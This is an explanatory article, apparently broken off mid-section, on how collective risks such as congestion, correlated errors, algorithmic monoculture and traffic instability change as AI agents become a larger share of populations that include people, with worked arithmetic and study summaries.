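# How collective risks change as AI agents become a larger share of interacting populations

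## What a rising share of AI agents means, and how risk can depend on it

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation without asking for approval of each step. Examples include automated cars, trading programs, and newer agents that make decisions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Many of these programs now operate alongside people on roads, in markets and on websites. People and agents form a mixed population when they affect one another's outcomes. Researchers in several fields study how the risk to everyone in such a population changes as agents replace people.

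*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports on a game played by people and language-model agents. Every morning, 20 commuters travel between the same two places on either of two identical roads, each of which gets slower as it fills. When 0, 5, 10, 15 or all 20 commuters left the choice of road to an AI agent, the average journey took about 62, 61, 62, 71 and 96 minutes, respectively. The average barely changed as the number of agents rose from 0 to 10, but it increased by more than half an hour as the number rose from 10 to 20.

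The agent share is the fraction of participants that are agents, so the five groups had shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. In other settings it can be a fraction of trades, vehicles or messages, and traffic engineers call it the penetration rate. Collective risk is the chance and size of harm from many participants' combined behaviour, even when each acts sensibly. For example, a traffic jam forms when many drivers pick the same road, though no single driver's choice causes it. Economists use the term congestion game for situations like this, where an option gets worse as more participants choose it.

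### One game, three curves

The arithmetic of the two roads is simple enough to show why share alone does not settle the risk. A road carrying *n* of the *N* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. If *p* is the fraction of commuters on the first road, the average journey is

T = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

which gives 60 minutes for an even split and 100 when everybody crowds onto one road. Let *s* be the agent share, and suppose every agent takes the first road every day. If the people split evenly regardless, then *p* = ½ + *s*/2 and the average is 60 + 40*s*². If the people notice and move to the emptier road, they can keep the roads balanced until the agents alone fill more than half of the total, and only after that does the average climb, as 60 + 160(*s* − ½)². In a third case everyone, agent or person, tosses a separate coin. The average is then 60 + 40/*N*, or 62 minutes for 20 commuters,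 whatever the share.

| Agent share | Everyone tosses a coin | Agents on one road, people split evenly | Agents on one road, people fill the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 62 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 62 | 70 | 60 |
| 75% | 62 | 82.5 | 70 |
| 100% | 62 | 100 | 100 |

*Average journey in minutes.*

The times that Ezaki and colleagues measured are close to the values in the last column. How risk changes with the share of agents therefore depends on how people respond to the agents as well as on the agents themselves.

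### Share, number and correlation

Discussions of "more AI agents" often run together three quantities that can move separately. The same game can isolate each of them.

The effect of AI agents can depend on their share of the population, even when their number and behaviour stay the same. Five agents that always take the same road make up a quarter of a group of 20 commuters but only a twentieth of a group of 100. If the people are evenly split between the roads, the agents add 2.5 minutes to the average journey in the small group and 0.1 minutes in the large one.

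Risk can also depend on the number of agents, even when their share stays the same. If agents make up the whole population and each tosses its own coin, 20 of them average 62 minutes and 50 of them average 60.8. The larger group is slightly safer because chance imbalances shrink as the group grows.

Correlation is how far participants' choices move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ten agents and ten people each toss their own coin, the average is 62 minutes. If the ten agents all follow one shared toss instead, the average rises to 71, even though their share and number haven't changed. In practice, correlation among agents often comes from homogeneity, meaning similarity that comes from shared models, data, instructions or infrastructure. For example, according to Tech Brew, the Chinese company Baidu had just over 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan, a city of more than 12 million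 people, when more than 100 of them stopped at the same time on the expressways in spring 2026. Vehicles that rely on common cloud systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance can fail together even when their share of traffic seems negligible.

### What a small deployment can and cannot predict

Most decisions about AI agents rest on experience with a few of them. Someone who has watched a pilot where agents make up 5% of the population and wants to know the risk at 50% has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on how risk changes as the share of agents grows.

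When each agent adds risk independently, the total risk grows in proportion to the number of agents. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo has remote staff who help its cars when they get stuck. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from regulators' data that these interventions stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in California in both the second and third quarters of 2026, while the miles driven rose 18%. A planner could extrapolate from that rate, at least until something makes many cars need help at once.

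Other effects level off as the share of AI agents rises. On a single-lane road without overtaking, one automated car that keeps strictly to the speed limit prevents every car behind it from speeding, so a second one further back changes little. In such cases, extrapolating from the effect of the first agents overestimates what later ones will add, whether the effect is good or bad.

A threshold is more dangerous because early results give no sign of it. In the last column of the table, the journey takes 60 minutes at a share of 10% and still takes 60 at 50%, but beyond that it lengthens quickly. A system's critical share is the share at which its behaviour changes in kind. A pilot that stays below the critical share can run for years without incident and provide no evidence about what happens above it.

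When the curve is U-shaped, extrapolating can get even the direction of change wrong. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups made up only of agents, in which each agent received either the previous day's travel times or a tip naming the emptier road, with a warning that others might switch to it. With 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 of 20 agents warned, the typical journey took 71, 65, 69, 80 and 95 minutes. About 70% of unwarned agents chose the previously emptier road, compared with only about 4% of warned ones, so warning roughly 30% of agents splits the traffic almost evenly. (These shares are of one kind of agent among agents, but the same logic applies to the share of agents among people.) Journeys were shortest with 5 of 20 agents warned and, in larger groups, with 12 of 50. Both are about a quarter, which suggests that the low point depends on the share of warned agents rather than their number.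 Extending the trend from zero to a quarter would have predicted the shortest journeys when every agent was warned, but those journeys were the longest.

Risk can also be highest when AI agents make up an intermediate share of the population. For example, at a crossing where automated cars settle priority by radio and human drivers by eye contact, trouble might arise only when one kind meets the other. If vehicles meet at random and a share *s* of them is automated, the chance of an unlike pair is 2*s*(1 − *s*). That is 18% when 10% of cars are automated, 50% when half are, and zero when all are. Extrapolating from a pilot with few automated cars would make full automation look disastrous, even though the risk falls once more than half of cars are automated. A slow transition would prolong the period of highest risk.

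### Where the question comes from

Traffic engineers began studying the effects of a rising share of automated cars because these cars will have to use the same lanes as human-driven ones for a long time. The two kinds of driver react with different delays and keep different gaps, so engineers compare the flow and stability of traffic at different proportions of automated cars. Researchers on financial markets similarly worried about trading programs that respond to each other's orders faster than any person can follow, and the May 2010 crash in US stocks made this concern urgent.

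The wider formulation, covering agents of all kinds, owes much to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation where nobody outside wants it, as between competing sellers. The report then lists seven factors that can produce these failures, and two of them bear directly on share: network effects and destabilising dynamics. (The other five are information asymmetries, selection pressures, commitment and trust, emergent agency and multi-agent security.)

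Network effects are consequences of who connects to whom. Hammond and colleagues argue that a network's basic properties change when AI nodes replace human ones. The network can grow larger because anyone can copy software, it runs faster, and it may become more densely connected. Many of the nodes will also run on a few similar underlying models, so they share weaknesses. In one of the report's experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the researchers tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On those figures, a chain made wholly of machines would do much more harm than a single machine step in a chain of human editors. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems. If so, counting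 AI agents would not show how often they interact with each other, so the researchers propose monitoring the proportions of human–human, human–AI and AI–AI interactions.

Destabilising dynamics arise when participants keep adjusting to one another. The report describes feedback loops, in which a system's output returns as its input and can amplify or dampen a disturbance, cycles that never settle, and phase transitions, in which a small change such as the arrival of some new agents tips the whole system into different behaviour. Phase transitions are the mechanism behind a critical share. The evidence for them was thin in early 2025. According to the report, most work had used small abstract games and simple learning programs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the publication, acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet appeared.

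### How large the share is now

Published figures exist for some settings but need careful reading. The most quoted are for the web. Cloudflare's network stands between more than 20% of the web and its visitors, and the company also sells site owners tools for controlling bots. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), posted on 30 September, put automated visitors at more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* reported a June reading of 57.5%. Yet TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), also using Cloudflare data, put bots at only 35.5% of all requests from July to September, up from 30.1% a year before. The higher figures appear to count only requests for HTML pages, as did the share of about 60% that Cloudflare gave at an August briefing, covered in DeveloperZine's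 *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* (2026). A person's browser also fetches the pictures and scripts on a page, which many crawlers skip, so counting all requests would lower the bots' share.

Most bots are not agents acting for someone, so none of these percentages measures the share of agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were made to collect training data for AI models. Cloudflare (2025) found that all AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2% of requests for HTML pages in 2025. Agents proper were still a tiny percentage of traffic that year, according to a study by the security firm Human Security, summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). They are growing fast from that small base, by about 1,700% in a year according to Cloudflare's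 August briefing. Their true share is probably still small, though agents that use an ordinary browser may be mistaken for people and not counted.

The robotaxi share in San Francisco is better defined, but comparing it across years can mislead. In June 2026 Waymo took 15% of the money passengers spent on ride-hailing in the city, according to a estimate from the data firm YipitData relayed by Darth Sahara (2026) in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. A year earlier The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) had reported 27%, also from YipitData. Yet Waymo's driverless rides across California grew 50% in the year to September 2026, when they reached 1,528,823, Hubbard reports. The lower share is at least partly due to a change in the area counted. A chart from the investment firm BOND shows that the 2025 series covered paid rides inside the San Francisco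 operating zone, and Darth Sahara notes that the area behind the figure changed as the service expanded. Both percentages also leave out private cars, buses and lorries, so Waymo's share of the vehicles on the street must be far lower.

Comparable counts for finance are hard to find and harder to define. A share of equity trading might refer to orders, completed trades or their value, and it might or might not include programs that only split a fund manager's large order into small pieces. A percentage of financial firms "using agents" would count a bank whose agent drafts memos the same as one whose agents trade. Any such count would also go out of date quickly. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven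 months in 2019 and every four months in 2024.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory gives the exact curve that follows from stated assumptions, including where a critical share lies, but it cannot establish whether real drivers or traders meet those assumptions. Experiments can test this, and a researcher who sets the share and holds the rest of the situation fixed learns what the share causes. But experiments usually involve small groups, a short time and a few widely spaced shares; the mixed groups in the two-road study had 20 seats and played 40 rounds. Simulation can cover every share and populations of any size, but it replaces the people with a model of people. Hammond and colleagues see the central difficulty as making a simulation faithful enough to predict and still simple enough to analyse. Observation of deployed systems involves real people and real stakes, but the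 share seldom changes without other things changing too. In San Francisco the fleet and its service area grew together, and every observation so far comes from low shares.

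## How correlated choices turn a small share into large swings

A small share of AI agents can move a whole system if they tend to make the same choice. To see by how much, suppose each of *N* traders either buys one unit of a stock (+1) or sells one (−1), with equal chances. Total demand, the sum of these choices, averages zero, but on any given day it swings to one side, and a dealer has to absorb the difference.

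The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each choice has a variance of 1, so *N* choices contribute *N*. People who decide independently add nothing further. Now let a fraction *p* of the traders be agents, and let any two agents' choices have correlation *r*. They form *pN*(*pN* − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds *r*:

Variance of total demand = *N* + *pN*(*pN* − 1)*r*

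The independent part of the variance grows in proportion to the population, while the correlated part grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The two are equal when the agents' share of the population, *p*, is about 1/√(*Nr*), where *N* is the population and *r* is the correlation between agents' choices. With a correlation of 0.3, that share is about 1.8% in a market of 10,000 traders, or 183 agents, and only 0.18% in a market of a million. In the smaller market, the standard deviation, which measures the typical swing, is 100 units with no agents, about 291 when agents make up 5% of traders, and about 557 at 10%.

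### Why a smooth rise can look like a threshold

Suppose the dealer can absorb an imbalance of 500 units in either direction. That is five standard deviations when everyone decides independently, so the buffer looks generous. The third column of the table gives the chance that the imbalance exceeds this limit, assuming total demand follows a normal distribution.

| Agent share | Standard deviation | Chance of overload, normal approximation | Chance of overload, agents copy one choice 30% of the time |
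|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 2% | 148 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 291 | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 557 | 37% | 30% |
| 50% | 2,740 | 86% | 30% |

If the traders choose once a day, the normal approximation implies an overload about once every four years at a share of 2%, every 12 days at 5%, and more than twice a week at 10%. The swings grow smoothly with the share, but because the buffer has a fixed size, someone who counted only overloads would conclude that the market had crossed a critical share around 3 or 4%, even though nothing about the traders changes there. Tracking the size of daily imbalances would reveal the trend long before the first overload.

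The normal approximation works well when total demand is the sum of many small, separate influences. It can fail badly when agents follow one signal, which acts as a single large influence. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a simple case in which all agents copy one common choice with probability *r* and otherwise each chooses independently. Every pair then has correlation *r*, so the variance is the same as before, but the risks in the last column differ. When agents are 5% of the population, the herd alone is as large as the buffer, and the approximation understates the risk of overload. At 50%, it overstates how often overload happens because the agents herd only 30% of the time, though each herd produces an imbalance of about 5,000 units.

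The chance that all agents fail together is especially sensitive to correlation. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one in 20 million questions. If the hidden scores that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about one in 2,000, and at a correlation of 0.5 it rises to about one in 70.

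### How many independent deciders there really are

The same arithmetic gives a useful summary of a group of agents. The average choice of *M* agents has variance (1 − *r*)/*M* + *r*. Adding agents shrinks the first part but never touches the second, which *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) labels a floor. A group of independent deciders whose average varied just as much would have

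*M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

members. With a correlation of 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent deciders, 100 are worth 3.3, and a million are still worth 3.3, because the expression approaches 1/*r*. Survey statisticians have long used this correction, since interviewing 20 neighbours reveals less than interviewing 20 strangers. Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts the number of effective deciders in AI wealth advice at about two, however many clients it serves.

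The effective number describes variance and can mislead about other things, such as how reliable a majority vote is. In the copying example, the agents still vote independently 70% of the time, and a larger panel then gives a more reliable majority. *The Phases of Hierarchy* therefore finds that adding members can keep making majority votes more reliable after the effective number has stopped growing.

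### Games where identical strategies overcrowd

So far *r* has been an assumption, but two classic models show how it can emerge from the way participants predict one another. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to visit El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only past attendance. No shared forecast can be right, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

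In Arthur's simulations, each person held a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 visitors and the rest forecast fewer, though nobody had designed that split. When too many people relied on rules that predicted a crowd, few came, and more people switched to the rules that had predicted a quiet night. Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone held the same set of rules. They would all follow the same forecast, so attendance could only be 0 or 100.

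Randomness also prevents large swings in attendance. Zambrano (2004) treated the problem as a game and computed its mixed-strategy equilibria, in which people go with some probability. If each of 100 people goes with a probability of 60%, attendance typically differs from 60 by only about five.

In the minority game, a simplified model by the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, a population can do even better than it would by choosing at random. Players repeatedly pick one of two options, and those in the minority win. Each player remembers the last few winning options and holds several strategies, which are tables that assign a choice to every possible recent history. Hart and Johnson's *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains the swings in how many players pick each option by counting the "crowd" that uses a strategy and the "anticrowd" that uses its exact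 opposite. Each crowd and its anticrowd together add an amount to the variance that depends on the square of the difference between their sizes.

When players have short memories, few strategies exist, so large crowds form and the swings exceed those of coin-tossers. With longer memories, the crowds shrink and the anticrowds cancel more of their effect, until the swings fall below the coin-toss level. With very long memories, hardly any two players share a strategy, so the population behaves like coin-tossers. In the variance formula, cancellation makes *r* negative. At *r* = −1/(*pN* − 1), the agents offset one another completely, and only the people's random choices contribute to the variance.

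Language-model agents don't seem to find this balance on their own. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that in a contest like El Farol they coordinated no better than people or simple baselines. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of 16 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each agent had one job to send to either a larger server, which could process six jobs per round, or a smaller one, which could process two. When the agents could see the previous round's requests, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose the larger server, the ten still waiting all switched to the smaller one, and the eight left after that all went back. Jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

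Diversity isn't always safer, though. Suppose a server can handle 40 jobs, and 100 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to send it one. They overload it 97% of the time. If they all follow the same toss, they overload it only half the time.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can do damage even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. The damage does not require an unexpected shock that hits every decision-maker at once, which is the usual worry about monoculture, borrowed from farming.

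In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. As an illustration, suppose that one of ten applicants is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the star first 50% of the time and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either fails, the star is equally likely to be anywhere else on the list. A firm's chance of hiring the star is then:

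| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 38% | 33% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 53% | 37% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms adopt it, each has a 37% chance of hiring a star, compared with 38% when both use their own recruiters. Two recruiters make separate mistakes, so the second firm often hires a star that the first one missed. If both firms use the same list and it ranks the wrong candidate first, the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking.

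Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though adopting it leaves them worse off in total.

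The loss in this illustration is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in another model of hiring with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves open how large the loss can get in other models.

A small average loss can still fall heavily on some people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that used language models to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that exclusion is legitimate, since the models may all reject an applicant who really is unsuitable.

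### How alike current models are

Kim and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by checking how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On a scale where chance is 0 and complete agreement is 1, these results are about 0.40 and 0.34. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

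Later studies found similar or stronger agreement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39 across three datasets, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. For people, the range was 4.0 to 5.8. In one dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

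*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software packages. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that miss a question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

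The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. These models are now old, and the method inflates the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

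Similarity is harder to measure when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models' metaphors about time and reported that the metaphors fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the earlier study's similarity threshold was too easy to pass, because 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed it just by responding to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained, however. The original study's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, and when Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% of them mentioned a river.

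One-word answers avoid the problem because they can be checked for exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models eight times each to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

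Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used a more realistic task. They had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance and compared the top picks with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. After a correction for sentence position and length, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. This ratio rose from 1.4 for pairs of 2024 models to 4.4 for pairs of 2026 models. In simulated markets, more capable models also trade more alike.

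### What correlation these measurements justify

None of these studies measured *r*, the correlation between agents' choices when they compete for the same thing. Correlated errors are an imperfect substitute, partly because agents also choose alike when they are both right. If two agents each pick the better of two options 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their choices still have a correlation of 0.49. The tests also didn't reproduce the different instructions, information and deadlines of agents that act for different users, which could make their choices less alike. Without a direct measurement, 0.3 is a reasonable starting value for agents from different companies that react to the same news.

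The situation can affect the correlation between agents' choices more than the model does. In the two-road game, if *N* agents have no advance preference for either road, the average journey takes 60 + 40[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N* minutes, so the correlation *r* can be calculated from the average time. In groups of 50 agents that all used GPT-5.4 mini, Ezaki and colleagues measured an average of 64 minutes when agents received only the tip naming the emptier road, 71 when they received the previous day's travel times, and 95 when they received the tip and its warning. Those times imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.26 and 0.87, so adding the one-sentence warning to the tip raised *r* about tenfold.

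The crossover share isn't very sensitive to this uncertainty, because it depends on the square root of *r*. For 10,000 traders, it is 3.5% at a correlation of 0.08 and 1.1% at 0.87. The chance of overload is far more sensitive. With agents making up 5% of traders and a buffer of 500, it rises from about 0.4% at the lower correlation to 29% at the higher one.

The assumption that people decide independently may matter even more. People who read the same news or watch the same prices do not decide independently. A correlation of 0.01 among 10,000 people would raise the standard deviation from 100 to about 1,000, and replacing 500 of them with agents would then make little difference. Agents add to the swings only to the extent that their choices are more correlated than those of the people they replace.

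### When correlation does no harm

If a bridge is closed, every route-planning program should direct drivers away from it, so perfect correlation among the programs is desirable. Similar choices cause harm when the shared judgement is wrong, or when it is right but there isn't enough of the chosen resource for everyone.

In the main part of their server study, Ezaki and colleagues made the larger server fail and then recover while the status report still listed it as down. For the final round, they compared agents that saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server with agents that didn't. Among agents built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, about 25% chose that server without the record and 100% chose it with the record. Missed deadlines were 30% without the record and 19% with it. Acting alike on correct information helped, but it also wasted capacity. Nine jobs remained and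 the recovered server could process only six, while the other server, which had room for two, stood idle. If the recovered server had had room for all nine, the unanimous choice would have been ideal.

The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. In some groups all the agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread their requests across both servers and more jobs got done, even though they chose each server about as often overall as agents that shared a number.

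## How feedback and committed minorities create critical shares

A true critical share comes from how participants respond to one another, so it doesn't depend on the size of the dealer's buffer. The overload threshold in the market of 10,000 traders was only an apparent critical share, since doubling the buffer would have roughly doubled it. A true one can arise when feedback changes sign, so that disturbances that used to shrink as they spread begin to grow, or the reverse. It can also arise when a state the population used to return to after every disturbance stops existing.

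Comparing populations of different sizes helps to distinguish a true threshold from a smooth crossover. The share at which correlated agents dominate the swings keeps falling as the market grows. The critical shares described below instead settle at a fixed value in large populations, and the change at that value becomes sharper as the population grows.

### A chain of followers

When a driver in a single-lane line of cars brakes slightly, the driver behind often reacts late and brakes a little harder. Suppose each human driver multiplies a speed disturbance by *g* = 1.05 and each automated car multiplies it by *a* = 0.80. After *n* cars, a fraction *s* of them automated, the disturbance has changed by a factor of

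*g*^((1 − *s*)*n*) × *a*^(*sn*)

The average logarithmic growth per car is therefore (1 − *s*) ln *g* + *s* ln *a*. The line damps the disturbance when this is negative, which happens when

*s* > ln *g* / (ln *g* − ln *a*)

Here ln *g* is 0.049 and ln *a* is −0.223, so the critical share is 0.049/0.272, or about 18%. Each automated car cancels the amplification of about 4.6 human drivers. Traffic engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it.

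| Automated share | After 20 cars | After 100 cars | After 200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 132 | 17,293 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 8.7 | 75 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

*Size of a disturbance relative to its original size.*

In a line of 20 cars, shares of 15 and 20% look much alike. After 200 cars, one line has multiplied the disturbance by five and the other has cut it by two-thirds. (The top right figure would turn a change of 1 km/h into one of 17,000 km/h. The formula holds only for small disturbances, and real cars come to a halt long before that.)

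A small pilot can reveal this threshold by measuring logarithmic growth per car, which falls in a straight line as the share rises. Accurate measurements at shares of 0 and 5% would be enough to predict the crossing at 18%, but counting traffic jams at those shares would not be.

The order of the cars doesn't change the final size of the disturbance, but it does change how large the disturbance gets for the drivers in between. If 18 automated cars are spread evenly among 82 human drivers, a disturbance grows by about 25% before the next automated car damps it. If all 82 people drive in front, it grows to 55 times its original size before it reaches an automated car. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) applies the same sum of logarithms to one automated car and the drivers behind it, and warns that string stability doesn't rule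 out collisions.

### Why the condition must hold at every frequency

A real driver's *g* varies with frequency, so the same driver may amplify a slow oscillation in speed and damp a quick one. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (Cui, Seibold and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires (1 − *s*) ln *g* + *s* ln *a* to be zero or less at every frequency. Any disturbance is a mixture of oscillations, and if a long line of vehicles amplifies even one of them, that one eventually dominates.

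*Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) gives an example in which the critical share of automated cars depends on how long each oscillation in traffic lasts. Human drivers in the example amplify oscillations longer than about nine seconds. The amplification peaks at 14 seconds, where each person adds 2.4% and each automated car removes 19%, so a 10% share of automated cars would be enough to cancel it. For an oscillation lasting a minute, each person adds only 0.27%, but each automated car removes only 1.5%, so the required share rises to 15.2%. Still slower oscillations raise it to 15.4%, which is the critical share for a long road. Testing only the most visible waves would therefore underestimate the critical share by a third.

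The every-frequency test is stricter than necessary on a short circular road, because only waves that fit around the circle can persist. With 24 human drivers, the test requires five automated cars, but Bahavarnia and Taha checked only the waves that fit and found that four are enough, or 14.3% of all cars. When they varied the human drivers' behaviour at random, the number rose to five, or 17.2%.

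The design of the automated car can move the critical share much further. In *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024), Bahavarnia and Taha kept the same human drivers but allowed the automated car a wider range of settings. The critical share fell to 0.54%, or one automated car for every 184 human drivers. But with those settings, the car barely reacts to the gap in front of it and takes more than three minutes to close most of an excess gap.

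In theory, the critical share can approach zero. Cui and colleagues proved that one automated car can stabilise traffic on a circular road with any number of human drivers, provided that it reacts strongly enough and nothing disturbs the traffic afterwards. But real drivers constantly create new disturbances, which grow from driver to driver until they reach the automated car. Taking these into account, Cui and colleagues estimated that one automated car can steady perhaps 20 to 40 vehicles, a share of 2.5 to 5%.

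Whether traffic needs automated cars to stay stable also depends on its density. Bahavarnia and Taha took their model of human drivers from Zheng, Wang and Li's *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), in which a driver's preferred speed depends on the gap ahead. These drivers amplify disturbances when a small change in the gap changes their preferred speed a lot. With these parameters, that happens at average spacings between about 13 and 27 metres. On an emptier or more crowded road, the line is stable without automated cars.

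If automated cars amplify disturbances too, *a* is above 1 and both logarithms are positive, so every weighted average of them is positive and no share of automated cars can stabilise the line. This is a practical worry because Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, found that all seven systems they tested amplify disturbances. Such cars can also create a threshold where none existed. If people damp disturbances by 3% each and automated cars amplify them by 5%, the line becomes unstable when the automated share exceeds 38%.

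### How a committed minority removes a consensus

Social conventions, such as which word to use for something, can have a critical share for a different reason. Everybody gains from doing what others do, so a convention normally recovers when a few people deviate. The critical mass is the smallest fraction of participants that can overturn the convention by always sticking to an alternative.

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated it for the naming game, a simple model of how people agree on a name. Each person knows name A, name B or both, and the game repeats these steps:

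1. Pick a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says one of the names that he or she knows, choosing at random if there are two.
3. If the listener already knows that name, both people forget the other one.
4. If the listener doesn't know it, he or she adds it to the list.

At the start, a fraction *p* of the population is committed to A, and everyone else knows only B. When a committed person says A to one of the others, the listener then knows both names. If the listener next hears B, they forget A, which is what usually happens while nearly everyone says B. But people who know both names sometimes say A themselves, which spreads it further.

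Xie and colleagues described this contest with a mean-field model, which tracks the fraction of a large population in each state and ignores individuals. If *A* and *B* are the fractions of uncommitted people who know only that name, and *M* is the fraction who know both, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*AB* + *M*² + *MA* + 1.5*pM*

d*B*/d*t* = −*AB* + *M*² + *MB* − *pB*

In the second equation, *AB* is the loss when people who knew only B hear A from converts, and *pB* is the loss when they hear it from the committed. The middle terms are net gains from people who knew both names and settled on B. Setting both equations to zero gives the steady states. One is stable, with most people using B. Another is a tipping point, from which the population can move in either direction.

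| Committed to A | Know only B, stable state | Know only B, tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
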